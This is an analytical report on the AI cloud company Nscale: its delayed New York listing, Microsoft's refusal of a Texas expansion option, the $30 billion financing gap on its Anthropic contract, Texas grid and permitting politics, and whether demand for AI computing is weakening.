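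In September Nscale raised another $3.36 billion to fund it until its listing, in a round led by Third Point, Daniel Loeb's American hedge fund. *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had wanted $3.5 billion and that $1 billion from Nvidia was still to come. If the total includes that $1 billion, Nscale had received about $2.4 billion of the round by late September.

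Nvidia owns shares in Nscale, backs about $860 million of its lease obligations and, after the listing, will be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares. Those shares would let Nvidia invest more without increasing its formal control over one of its customers. Nscale spends much of what it raises on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia gets some of its investment back as sales. Nvidia's support is therefore weaker evidence of Nscale's prospects than the same sum from an investor that sells nothing to Nscale.

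Nscale expects to run short even after the September round, and Dina quotes the company as writing, "We will require additional capital to fund our business." *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Nscale had previously said its resources would last at least another 12 months, but said in November that it would need more financing in 2027. A company that has just raised more than $3 billion would not normally change its forecast like this unless its plans had become more expensive or it no longer expected money from a listing to arrive in time.

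### The Anthropic contract still needs $30 billion

Nscale's largest contract, with Anthropic, is also the furthest from being financed. Anthropic is due to pay up to $44.6 billion over six years for the first building in West Virginia. To build it, Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity, 东方财富网 reports. Nscale said in its September filing that nobody had yet committed any of the financing.

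The $30 billion comes to about $65 million per megawatt. That is more than The Information's figure of $50 million per megawatt for AI equipment, but it is plausible because this site also needs new buildings and its own gas generators.

If Nscale borrowed all $30 billion and repaid a sixth of it at the end of each year, each percentage point of annual interest would cost it $1.05 billion over the six years.

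| | At 7% interest | At 9% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from Anthropic | $44.6 billion | $44.6 billion |
| Repayment of the loan | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Interest over six years | $7.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Left for running costs, tax and profit | $7.3 billion | $5.2 billion |

An extra two percentage points of interest would cost Nscale about $2.1 billion over the contract, more than a quarter of what it would otherwise have left. The table somewhat understates Nscale's return, because the buildings and generators should outlast the contract and could serve another tenant. But it also leaves out interest during construction, which would lower the return.

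In practice lenders would not provide the whole sum. If they covered 60%, the low estimate of the share covered by Nscale's loan at Madison, the company would need another $12 billion from shareholders, Nvidia or Anthropic. If they covered only a quarter, the most that the Texas loan seems to cover, it would need $22.5 billion, which is more than some investors thought all of Nscale was worth in October.

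Anthropic may terminate the contract if Nscale fails to get financing or to bring the project into service on time. Lenders want a firm contract before they commit, but this one won't be fully firm until they do. Project developers often face this problem and usually solve it by signing the financing and removing the customer's right to terminate at about the same time.

The lack of a loan in September was not alarming in itself, because Anthropic had signed only three weeks before the filing, and Nscale had taken ten and a half months to get a loan for its Microsoft contract in Texas. But if this loan took as long, it would not arrive until July 2027, and Nscale hopes to have the first building running that year.

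Less is public about when Microsoft may terminate its contracts with Nscale. Loughton shows that Microsoft can leave a signed agreement before the delivery date, at least when the site has no power. It may also be able to cancel late batches, as it can with Nebius. Microsoft's refusal of the second phase in Texas did not reduce the contract total, but a serious delay to the first phase would reduce it substantially, because that phase is worth roughly $12 billion, or 28% of Microsoft's orders.

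### What the refusal takes away

Nscale lost the chance of more business from Microsoft. At late 2025 prices, the second phase would have added $22 billion to $41 billion to its contracts, an increase of 21% to 40%.

The increase would also have made Nscale more dependent on one customer. With the second phase included, Microsoft would have accounted for 52% to 59% of the contract total instead of 42%. Investors who worry about such concentration might have preferred a second phase with a different tenant.

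Nscale also could not easily have paid for the second phase. If equipment cost 60% of the rent, as at IREN, the second phase would have needed $13 billion to $25 billion of equipment. Nscale would have had to raise this money for a start in late 2027 while also looking for the $30 billion for West Virginia. A prepayment from Microsoft at IREN's rate would have covered only a third of the equipment. Nscale already expects to run short of money in 2027, so the refusal may have come as some relief.

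Nscale's more lasting loss is the benefit of Microsoft's top credit rating, which almost no other possible tenant has. With another tenant, lenders would probably charge Nscale more or lend it less. If its borrowing cost rose by one percentage point, Nscale would at first pay about $130 million to $250 million more a year in interest on the equipment. A weaker tenant might also have to offer a deposit or find a guarantor before banks would lend.

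Nscale would bear this cost only if it built the second phase. It had probably not yet ordered chips for the project when Microsoft declined. It may have spent some money on land, planning or a place in the queue for power, but most of that would be useful to another tenant.

### What Nscale told investors about Texas and Loughton

The September filing probably did not state plainly that Microsoft had declined the Texas option. The filing had been public for seven weeks when the Financial Times and Reuters reported the refusal, yet both still relied on unnamed sources.

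Leaving the refusal out of the prospectus was not necessarily improper. American law requires a prospectus to include the facts investors need to avoid being misled, but not every sale the company failed to make. If Nscale described the second phase only as land and power it might develop, Microsoft's decision did not affect that description. If it presented Microsoft as the likely tenant, investors had a strong reason to want to know about the refusal. Nscale's website still carried the sentence about the option, which doesn't help the company's case.

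The totals may be out of date because Microsoft has since pulled out of Loughton. They date from 31 August, and the exit became public on 18 October, when The Telegraph described it as recent. If Nscale was still counting the site at the end of August, removing the estimated $2.7 billion would reduce Microsoft's contracts to about $41.1 billion and the overall total to $100.7 billion. Microsoft's share would barely change, at 41%.

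Reuters' source and Rijo both used the August total in November, so neither shows whether Nscale had adjusted it for Loughton.

### How much is Nscale worth?

Nscale plans to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* gives a reported target valuation of $35 billion, well over twice the $14.6 billion at which the company raised money in March. Nscale hopes to sell about $3 billion of shares, according to Forkast. Its September filing left the price range and number of shares blank, which is normal at that stage.

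Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley are leading the sale. Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan arranged Nscale's Texas and Madison loans, so they know its projects well but also earn fees from its expansion.

On 19 October, 李 reported that a group of investors had suggested valuing Nscale at $16 billion to $19 billion, rather than the roughly $30 billion it had been seeking. One reason was that a planned share sale by Firmus, an Australian company that builds AI data centres, had failed. Nscale was still answering the SEC's comments on its filing and had not started its roadshow, the meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors.

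Nscale had raised $3.36 billion since its March valuation of $14.6 billion, and the two add up to about $18 billion. These investors therefore seem to have valued Nscale at roughly its March price plus the new money, with little or no credit for the $44.6 billion Anthropic contract it had signed in between.

A low listing price would also leave existing shareholders with a smaller stake in Nscale. Up to $1.5 billion of the planned pre-listing money was to come from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Forkast reports that holders would convert at a double-digit discount to the listing price, and at a company value of no more than $30 billion. If Nscale listed at $35 billion, that limit would apply, and $1.5 billion of notes would become about 5% of the company. At $17.5 billion, with a 10% discount, they would become about 9.5%. Selling $3 billion of new shares would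 take roughly another 17% at the lower valuation, compared with 9% at the higher one.

Much of the criticism of Nscale's $35 billion target concerns data centers that haven't been built. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company a "puny" newcomer among neoclouds. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) notes its well-known board members, including Nick Clegg and Sheryl Sandberg, but calls its potential untested.

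Judging by the accounts, the critics have a good case. At a $35 billion valuation, investors would be paying about 85 times Nscale's annualised second-quarter revenue. That price could still be fair if most of the contracts led to working data centres, but 97.5% of their value had yet to reach that stage, and Nscale was already behind schedule in Norway.

Nscale and Aker have mostly responded by playing down individual setbacks, as they did with Loughton. In Nscale's funding announcement in March, Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, expressed "full confidence in Nscale's ability to deliver responsibly in Norway". Aker is one of Nscale's largest shareholders, and Eriksen made the statement before the reports of a six-month delay in Norway.

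A better defence is that any supplier growing this fast will have far more contracts than finished buildings. One of Nscale's customers is among the most creditworthy companies in the world, and it ordered more capacity in April after about seven months as a customer. That reasonably answers doubts about demand, but it is less help with doubts about whether Nscale can pay for and finish the sites.

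### Why Nscale postponed the listing

Nscale had hoped to list in 2026. By early December it was considering the first quarter of 2027, most likely March. People familiar with the plans said the date could still change or even move forward.

The order of events makes it unlikely that the news from Texas was the main cause.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Nscale files for a listing |
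| 18 October | Microsoft has left Loughton |
| 19 October | Some investors suggest a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion |
| 5 November | Microsoft has declined the Texas option |
| 10 November | Nscale is considering a delay until 2027 |
| 23 November | Nscale is slowing its hiring |
| 3 December | Nscale is aiming for the first quarter of 2027 |

Investors were asking for a much lower price more than two weeks before the Texas story appeared. Some may have heard about the refusal privately, since Microsoft had reportedly decided months before the September filing, but 李's report gives other reasons for the lower price. The day after the Loughton story broke, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) had already linked Microsoft's exit from that site to doubts about the listing.

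The Telegraph reported a possible delay five days after the Texas story, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report at the time, but the December reports support it. Nobody has reported that Microsoft's refusal caused the delay, but it may have made Nscale's managers more set on a delay they were already considering, particularly because it was the second piece of bad news about Microsoft in three weeks.

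Other explanations for the IPO delay have more support. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes it to weaker investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, the neoclouds investors would most naturally compare with Nscale, fell heavily in November, which may have given Nscale a reason to wait for better prices.

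Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, told employees in November that the company would pause most hiring for several months and cut non-essential spending, according to 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026). Its staff had grown from about 300 to about 1,100 since the start of the year. The slowdown mainly affects office functions and excludes the people who build data centres, so it should not directly delay the Texas or West Virginia sites. The savings will also be far smaller than the cost of those sites. If each of the 1,100 employees cost $200,000 a year, the entire payroll would be $220 million, less than 1% of what Nscale needs for Anthropic's building.

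The listing would have supplied only about a tenth of that $30 billion. It matters more because a listed company can borrow from a wider range of lenders and sell more shares later, and Nscale now has to approach lenders without that advantage. Existing shareholders will also have to wait longer to sell their shares. Directors, executives and nearly all other holders are expected to agree not to sell for 180 days after the listing, so if Nscale lists in March, most of them couldn't sell until September 2027.

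A March listing would probably also require audited accounts for all of 2026. Investors could then see how Nscale's revenue and debts had changed since June, including any revenue from the first phase in Texas.

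## Who else could rent the Texas capacity, and is demand for AI computing weakening?

Another company could rent the second phase in Texas, but the state's grid operator has so far only provisionally accepted the expansion. Nscale will probably have less trouble finding an interested customer than securing the power, chips and money. Demand for AI computing was still growing in late 2026, and in most earlier cases where Microsoft gave up capacity that had power, someone else took it.

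### How ready is the second phase?

The expansion depends on Ionic Digital, Nscale's landlord at the Cedarvale campus. Ionic wants to raise the site's grid supply from 234 MW to 700 MW by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Revenue Rises 31% as AI Leasing Replaces Bitcoin Mining*. That would add 466 MW, almost exactly the smaller of the two estimates for the second phase. So 700 MW was probably the planned size of the whole campus, misreported in Nscale's original announcement as the size of the addition.

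Work has started, but most of it is electrical. According to Quartr's *Ionic Digital (IOND) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, Ionic plans to spend $40 million to $50 million on the campus in 2026, and most of its second-quarter spending went to the substation. Buildings and chips for another 466 MW would cost many billions of dollars more.

| What a tenant needs | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Site | Ionic controls it; Nscale leases the first 234 MW |
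| Grid connection | Provisional status only; final decision still to come |
| Utility works | Two projects under construction |
| Electrical equipment | Construction contract signed and transformers ordered |
| Environmental permits | Ionic does not appear to have said which it holds |
| Chips | Nscale's loan supports 275 MW of computers; no known financing for more |

Nscale has to rent 89 MW of the expansion if it becomes available, which probably explains why its Texas loan supports more computers than the first phase can power. With the 89 MW, Nscale would have 323 MW, enough for 275 MW of computers plus cooling and other losses. If Nscale has already assigned that power to a customer, perhaps Microsoft, only about 377 MW still needs a tenant.

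Quartr's *Ionic Digital (IOND) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) mentions a right of first refusal on 377 MW at the campus but doesn't name the holder. Such a right usually lets the holder match another bidder's offer before the owner can accept it. Nscale is the most likely holder because it is already the tenant. If so, it could keep a rival out, but only by matching the rival's offer.

Nscale would pay about $300 million a year for 377 MW at the current rent of about $0.8 million per megawatt a year, before buying any chips. It has owed fixed rent on the first phase since 1 August. Ionic pays no penalty if the expansion fails, so Nscale would take a risk by promising a customer a firm start date.

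### How Texas connects very large users

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, used to study each large connection request separately, but this became slow and repetitive as requests increased. Requests totalled 474 GW in July, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2026), several times the most power the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. Many of these projects will never be built, and some companies apply at several sites for the same data centre.

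In June 2026, ERCOT's board unanimously backed a one-time replacement called Batch Zero (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, 2026, *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections*), and state regulators approved it the same month. ERCOT now studies qualifying projects of 75 MW or more together and determines how much power the grid can supply them. Projects that were far enough along under the old system can receive "Base Load" status, which lets them keep the capacity they requested without competing for what is left.

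Ionic's 466 MW has that status provisionally, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Gets Provisional ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion*. ERCOT still has to verify the project and make a final decision, under the supervision of the state's Public Utility Commission. Even so, Ionic is ahead of most applicants, since nearly 90% of 438 GW of requests were still under study in September, according to *Soluna's 166 MW ERCOT 'Base Load' Win* (Raman, 2026).

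Investors value this status. IREN's shares rose 7% when its 2 GW site at Sweetwater, Texas, received it, and the company called grid connections "the scarcest input in this entire industry". Raman (2026) also reports in *Texas Greenlights 2GW Data Center Without Naming the Grid's Cost* that operators price grid access at nearly $25 million per megawatt. That looks far too high for Ward County. Judging from its August share price and reported loss per share, all of Ionic was worth roughly $3 billion, or less than $4 million for each of the 822 MW it controls.

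### What the governor-elect's pledge could stop

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the 3 November election for governor, promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for residents (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She later said it would cover "any new permits". The pledge has no legal force before she takes office on 19 January 2027.

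Her Republican opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, has already restricted data centres without a new law. In August he paused approvals to power up new large data centres while ERCOT audited them. On 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and stormwater permits, to stop issuing them to data centres. Some construction permits still got through an automated filing system until the commission suspended 17 of them and switched to paper applications. The commission was issuing permits again by 16 November, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

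Hinojosa could issue a similar order on her first day. She will also choose who chairs the environmental commission and the Public Utility Commission, though the state Senate has to confirm any new commissioners. Her choice of chairs matters more to Ionic than an order would, because the utility commission oversees the grid decision Ionic is waiting for.

The pledge should not stop the first phase in Texas, which already has its grid connection, unless the campus needs a new permit. It is more likely to affect the second phase. That phase would use grid power, so it should need fewer air permits than a site with its own gas turbines, but backup generators and construction can still require permits. If Ionic lacks any of these permits, it has about nine weeks to get them, between the end of Abbott's pause and Hinojosa's first day.

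ERCOT plans to publish the results of its audit on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. By early November it had answers from 433 of the 465 projects it had asked about.

A permanent law will take longer, because the legislature doesn't meet until 12 January and bills it passes in the spring generally would not take effect until 1 September 2027. Walden (2026) reports in *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* that Democrats won most of the state's leadership posts and now have to decide how to restrain the industry. Hinojosa wants developers to prove that households won't pay more for power or water, to hire licensed union workers and to stop using nondisclosure agreements.

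She also wants to end the state's 20-year sales tax exemption for large data centres, which may cost a tenant more than a short pause. Repeal has bipartisan support, including from 23 of the 31 state senators. Equipment for 377 MW would cost $11 billion to $19 billion at the prices from the IREN contract and The Information. If all of it lost the exemption, the state's 6.25% sales tax would add $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion. But the legislature might let existing projects keep the exemption, and nobody has said whether Cedarvale qualifies for it.

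Since the election, Hinojosa has tried to reassure companies, saying she doesn't hate data centres. But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think Abbott's late permits have made an early deal between her and developers less likely. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says its members will keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). For the second phase, a delay of several months seems more likely than a permanent ban, but a customer that needs computing in late 2027 might not want to wait to find out.

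### Who might take the space?

Nobody has announced a new tenant. Reuters' source mentioned only talks with several major customers, as EconoTimes reported.

Anthropic is the most plausible tenant. It is already Nscale's largest customer by contract value, and DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* later reported that the two companies were discussing another contract of the same size. At the first contract's price per megawatt, $45 billion would pay for about 460 MW, nearly the whole Texas expansion. The deal could instead be for a second building in West Virginia, where Anthropic has taken the first of three. West Virginia may be more likely, because Nscale controls that campus and plans to generate its own power there.

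A second $45 billion contract would raise Anthropic's share of Nscale's signed business from 43% to about 60%. Nscale would have filled the space but would depend more on Anthropic than it did on Microsoft at the end of August.

Anthropic has several other suppliers. *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a 20-year, $19 billion lease in July 2026 with TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, for a data centre in Kentucky. If nobody exercised the right of first refusal, Ionic could in principle offer Anthropic a similar lease in Ward County without going through Nscale. Wallstreetcn, which published 李's article, also reported a $35 billion computing agreement between Anthropic and the neocloud Lambda around the start of September.

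OpenAI is another possible tenant, although it left Nscale's projects in Norway and Britain. The same site reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun competing for data centres of only 20 to 30 MW. A company willing to rent sites that small might well be interested in 377 MW. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has also looked at expanding in Texas, but it seems to prefer building or converting its own sites.

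Google is a weaker candidate, since the internal review that led it to pass on West Virginia could apply to Texas as well.

Any of these companies would probably pay more than Microsoft would have paid in late 2025. Over a contract, 377 MW would bring in about $20 billion at the Norwegian price per GPU and about $37 billion at Anthropic's price, though the two prices are not strictly comparable. Nscale could therefore end up better off without Microsoft's order if lenders accept the new customer's credit and the power arrives.

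### What happened when Microsoft turned down CoreWeave

Microsoft had reportedly declined a large option once before, with CoreWeave, which was also preparing to sell shares at the time. On 6 March 2025, days after CoreWeave filed for its listing, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its commitments with the company. CoreWeave denied any cancellations.

Four days later, CoreWeave announced a five-year contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. Semafor then reported that Microsoft had declined an option for nearly $12 billion of extra capacity, and that OpenAI had taken its place.

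CoreWeave's denial and Semafor's report can both be true, because a customer that lets an option lapse hasn't cancelled anything. The denial does conflict with the earlier claim that Microsoft dropped actual commitments, and the public evidence doesn't settle that dispute. The two contract values are close enough to suggest that OpenAI took over roughly the capacity Microsoft had declined, but they don't prove that it got the same data centres.

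CoreWeave still went public that month, raising $1.5 billion by selling shares at $40 each, below its planned range of $47 to $55. OpenAI enlarged its CoreWeave contract twice in 2025, to about $22.4 billion in total. Microsoft remained CoreWeave's main customer and provided about 67% of its revenue that year, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited by 李, slightly more than in 2024. The declined option did little to reduce CoreWeave's business, either with Microsoft or overall.

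Nscale is in a weaker position than CoreWeave was. CoreWeave had its replacement contract before the public learned of the option, while Nscale had not announced one by early December, at least four months after Microsoft reportedly said no. CoreWeave also had nearly $2 billion of revenue in 2024, so investors could judge how it ran its data centres, whereas Nscale had $33 million of revenue in 2025.

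The two refusals may also have had different causes. Microsoft was OpenAI's main source of computing until early 2025 and had rented from CoreWeave partly to serve it. When OpenAI signed with CoreWeave directly, it may have been buying capacity that Microsoft would otherwise have rented for it. Nobody has reported a similar customer behind the Texas option.

### The cancelled leases of early 2025

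A few weeks before the CoreWeave story, reports that Microsoft was abandoning data centres caused similar worry. In February 2025, TD Cowen said that Microsoft had cancelled American leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two landlords. In March, TD Cowen said Microsoft had given up about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over six months, mainly because it had decided not to support more of OpenAI's training work.

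Microsoft said it might slow or adjust construction in some places but would keep growing in every region. It kept to its plan to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year, and spent about $88 billion. It expects to spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026.

TD Cowen's reports were probably accurate about the leases, but they were a poor guide to Microsoft's total spending. The analysts said that Google had taken some of the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta had taken some in the United States. Demand for AI computing did not fall for at least 18 months after the cancellations.

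That doesn't guarantee the same outcome this time. Microsoft's yearly spending has roughly doubled since then, from $88 billion to $170 billion, so it has more room to cut back.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

New contracts are the clearest evidence that demand remains strong. Wallstreetcn reported in September that Anthropic had secured $517 billion of computing in 11 months and was still behind OpenAI. The second phase in Texas, at about $24 billion for 466 MW, would be less than 5% of that total. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) reports that new agreements continued into December, including some involving Amazon's cloud business and the investment firm Blackstone.

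Suppliers' accounts show that some of this demand has turned into revenue. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports that TeraWulf's third-quarter revenue rose 50.7% from a year earlier and that computing leases made up about 83% of it. Ionic earned 90% of its second-quarter revenue from leasing, mostly from a campus that was still mining bitcoin in late 2025. Because these companies rent out powered space, their results show that neoclouds and AI companies are paying for sites, but not whether all the chips there are in use.

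Rental prices would be a better test, because they fall quickly when chips sit idle. Amy Hood's July comment on spot prices and Anthropic's high price in West Virginia both point to scarcity, but one remark and one long contract are weak evidence about the whole market.

### Signs of strain

Most of the strain in late 2026 involved money and power. According to 李, the investment firm Redburn warned that companies like Nscale have high leasing costs, depend heavily on debt, and can grow only while lenders are willing to lend. Nscale, for example, had signed a contract with Anthropic but still had no committed financing for it in September.

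Some suppliers also need help from Nvidia to make their promises credible. Nvidia is backing the first five years of Nscale's lease payments to Ionic. Wallstreetcn described Nvidia as the "matchmaker" in Anthropic's contract with Lambda. If Nvidia became less willing to support its customers, some of them might have to cancel orders even with tenants waiting.

Investors have become more selective. In *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*, Lee (2026) linked the Texas refusal to doubts about the share sale. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius also fell heavily in November. But in August, Ionic's shares were about 27% above the reference price for its July listing. Investors seem to have been more willing to pay for an existing grid connection than for a neocloud's plans, at least before the November falls.

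Local opposition could lead to more cancelled projects. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in 40 of them they favoured restrictions or opposed development, Mesa reports. New York had already halted new hyperscale data centres in July. These measures limit supply, so they could make computing more expensive while demand keeps rising. They also make sites with power and permits more valuable, and Cedarvale may become one of those sites.

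### Has demand fallen, or moved?

The cases involving Microsoft and OpenAI look more like demand shifting between customers than demand falling across the market. In a shift, other customers would take the sites that had power, and sites without it would wait for tenants. A market-wide fall would leave even powered sites empty, lower rents and make it hard for suppliers to replace customers who left.

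| Capacity given up | Who gave it up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave option, nearly $12 billion | Microsoft | OpenAI signed for about the same amount |
| About 2 GW of projects, 2024–2025 | Microsoft | Google and Meta took some of it |
| Half of Narvik, Norway | OpenAI | Microsoft took it |
| First building in West Virginia | Microsoft | Anthropic took it |
| Loughton, England | Microsoft | No announced tenant; no grid power until the 2030s |
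| Second phase in Texas | Microsoft | No announced tenant; no final grid approval |

The two sites without a replacement tenant are the two whose grid power is missing or unconfirmed. This suggests power is the main obstacle, although the West Virginia site had a tenant before its generators were running. Six cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and a project that nobody wanted might never have made the news.

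Microsoft's refusal is therefore weak evidence about total demand. It shows that one customer, with plenty of other capacity on the way, did not want this site on these terms.

A better reason for concern is that much of the new demand comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have signed contracts that they can pay for only if their sales keep growing quickly. OpenAI had already cut its infrastructure plans by more than half by April 2026, though other buyers have so far taken over what it dropped. If both companies cut back at once, suppliers would have to find new tenants for many large sites, and Microsoft has already shown that it will turn down capacity.
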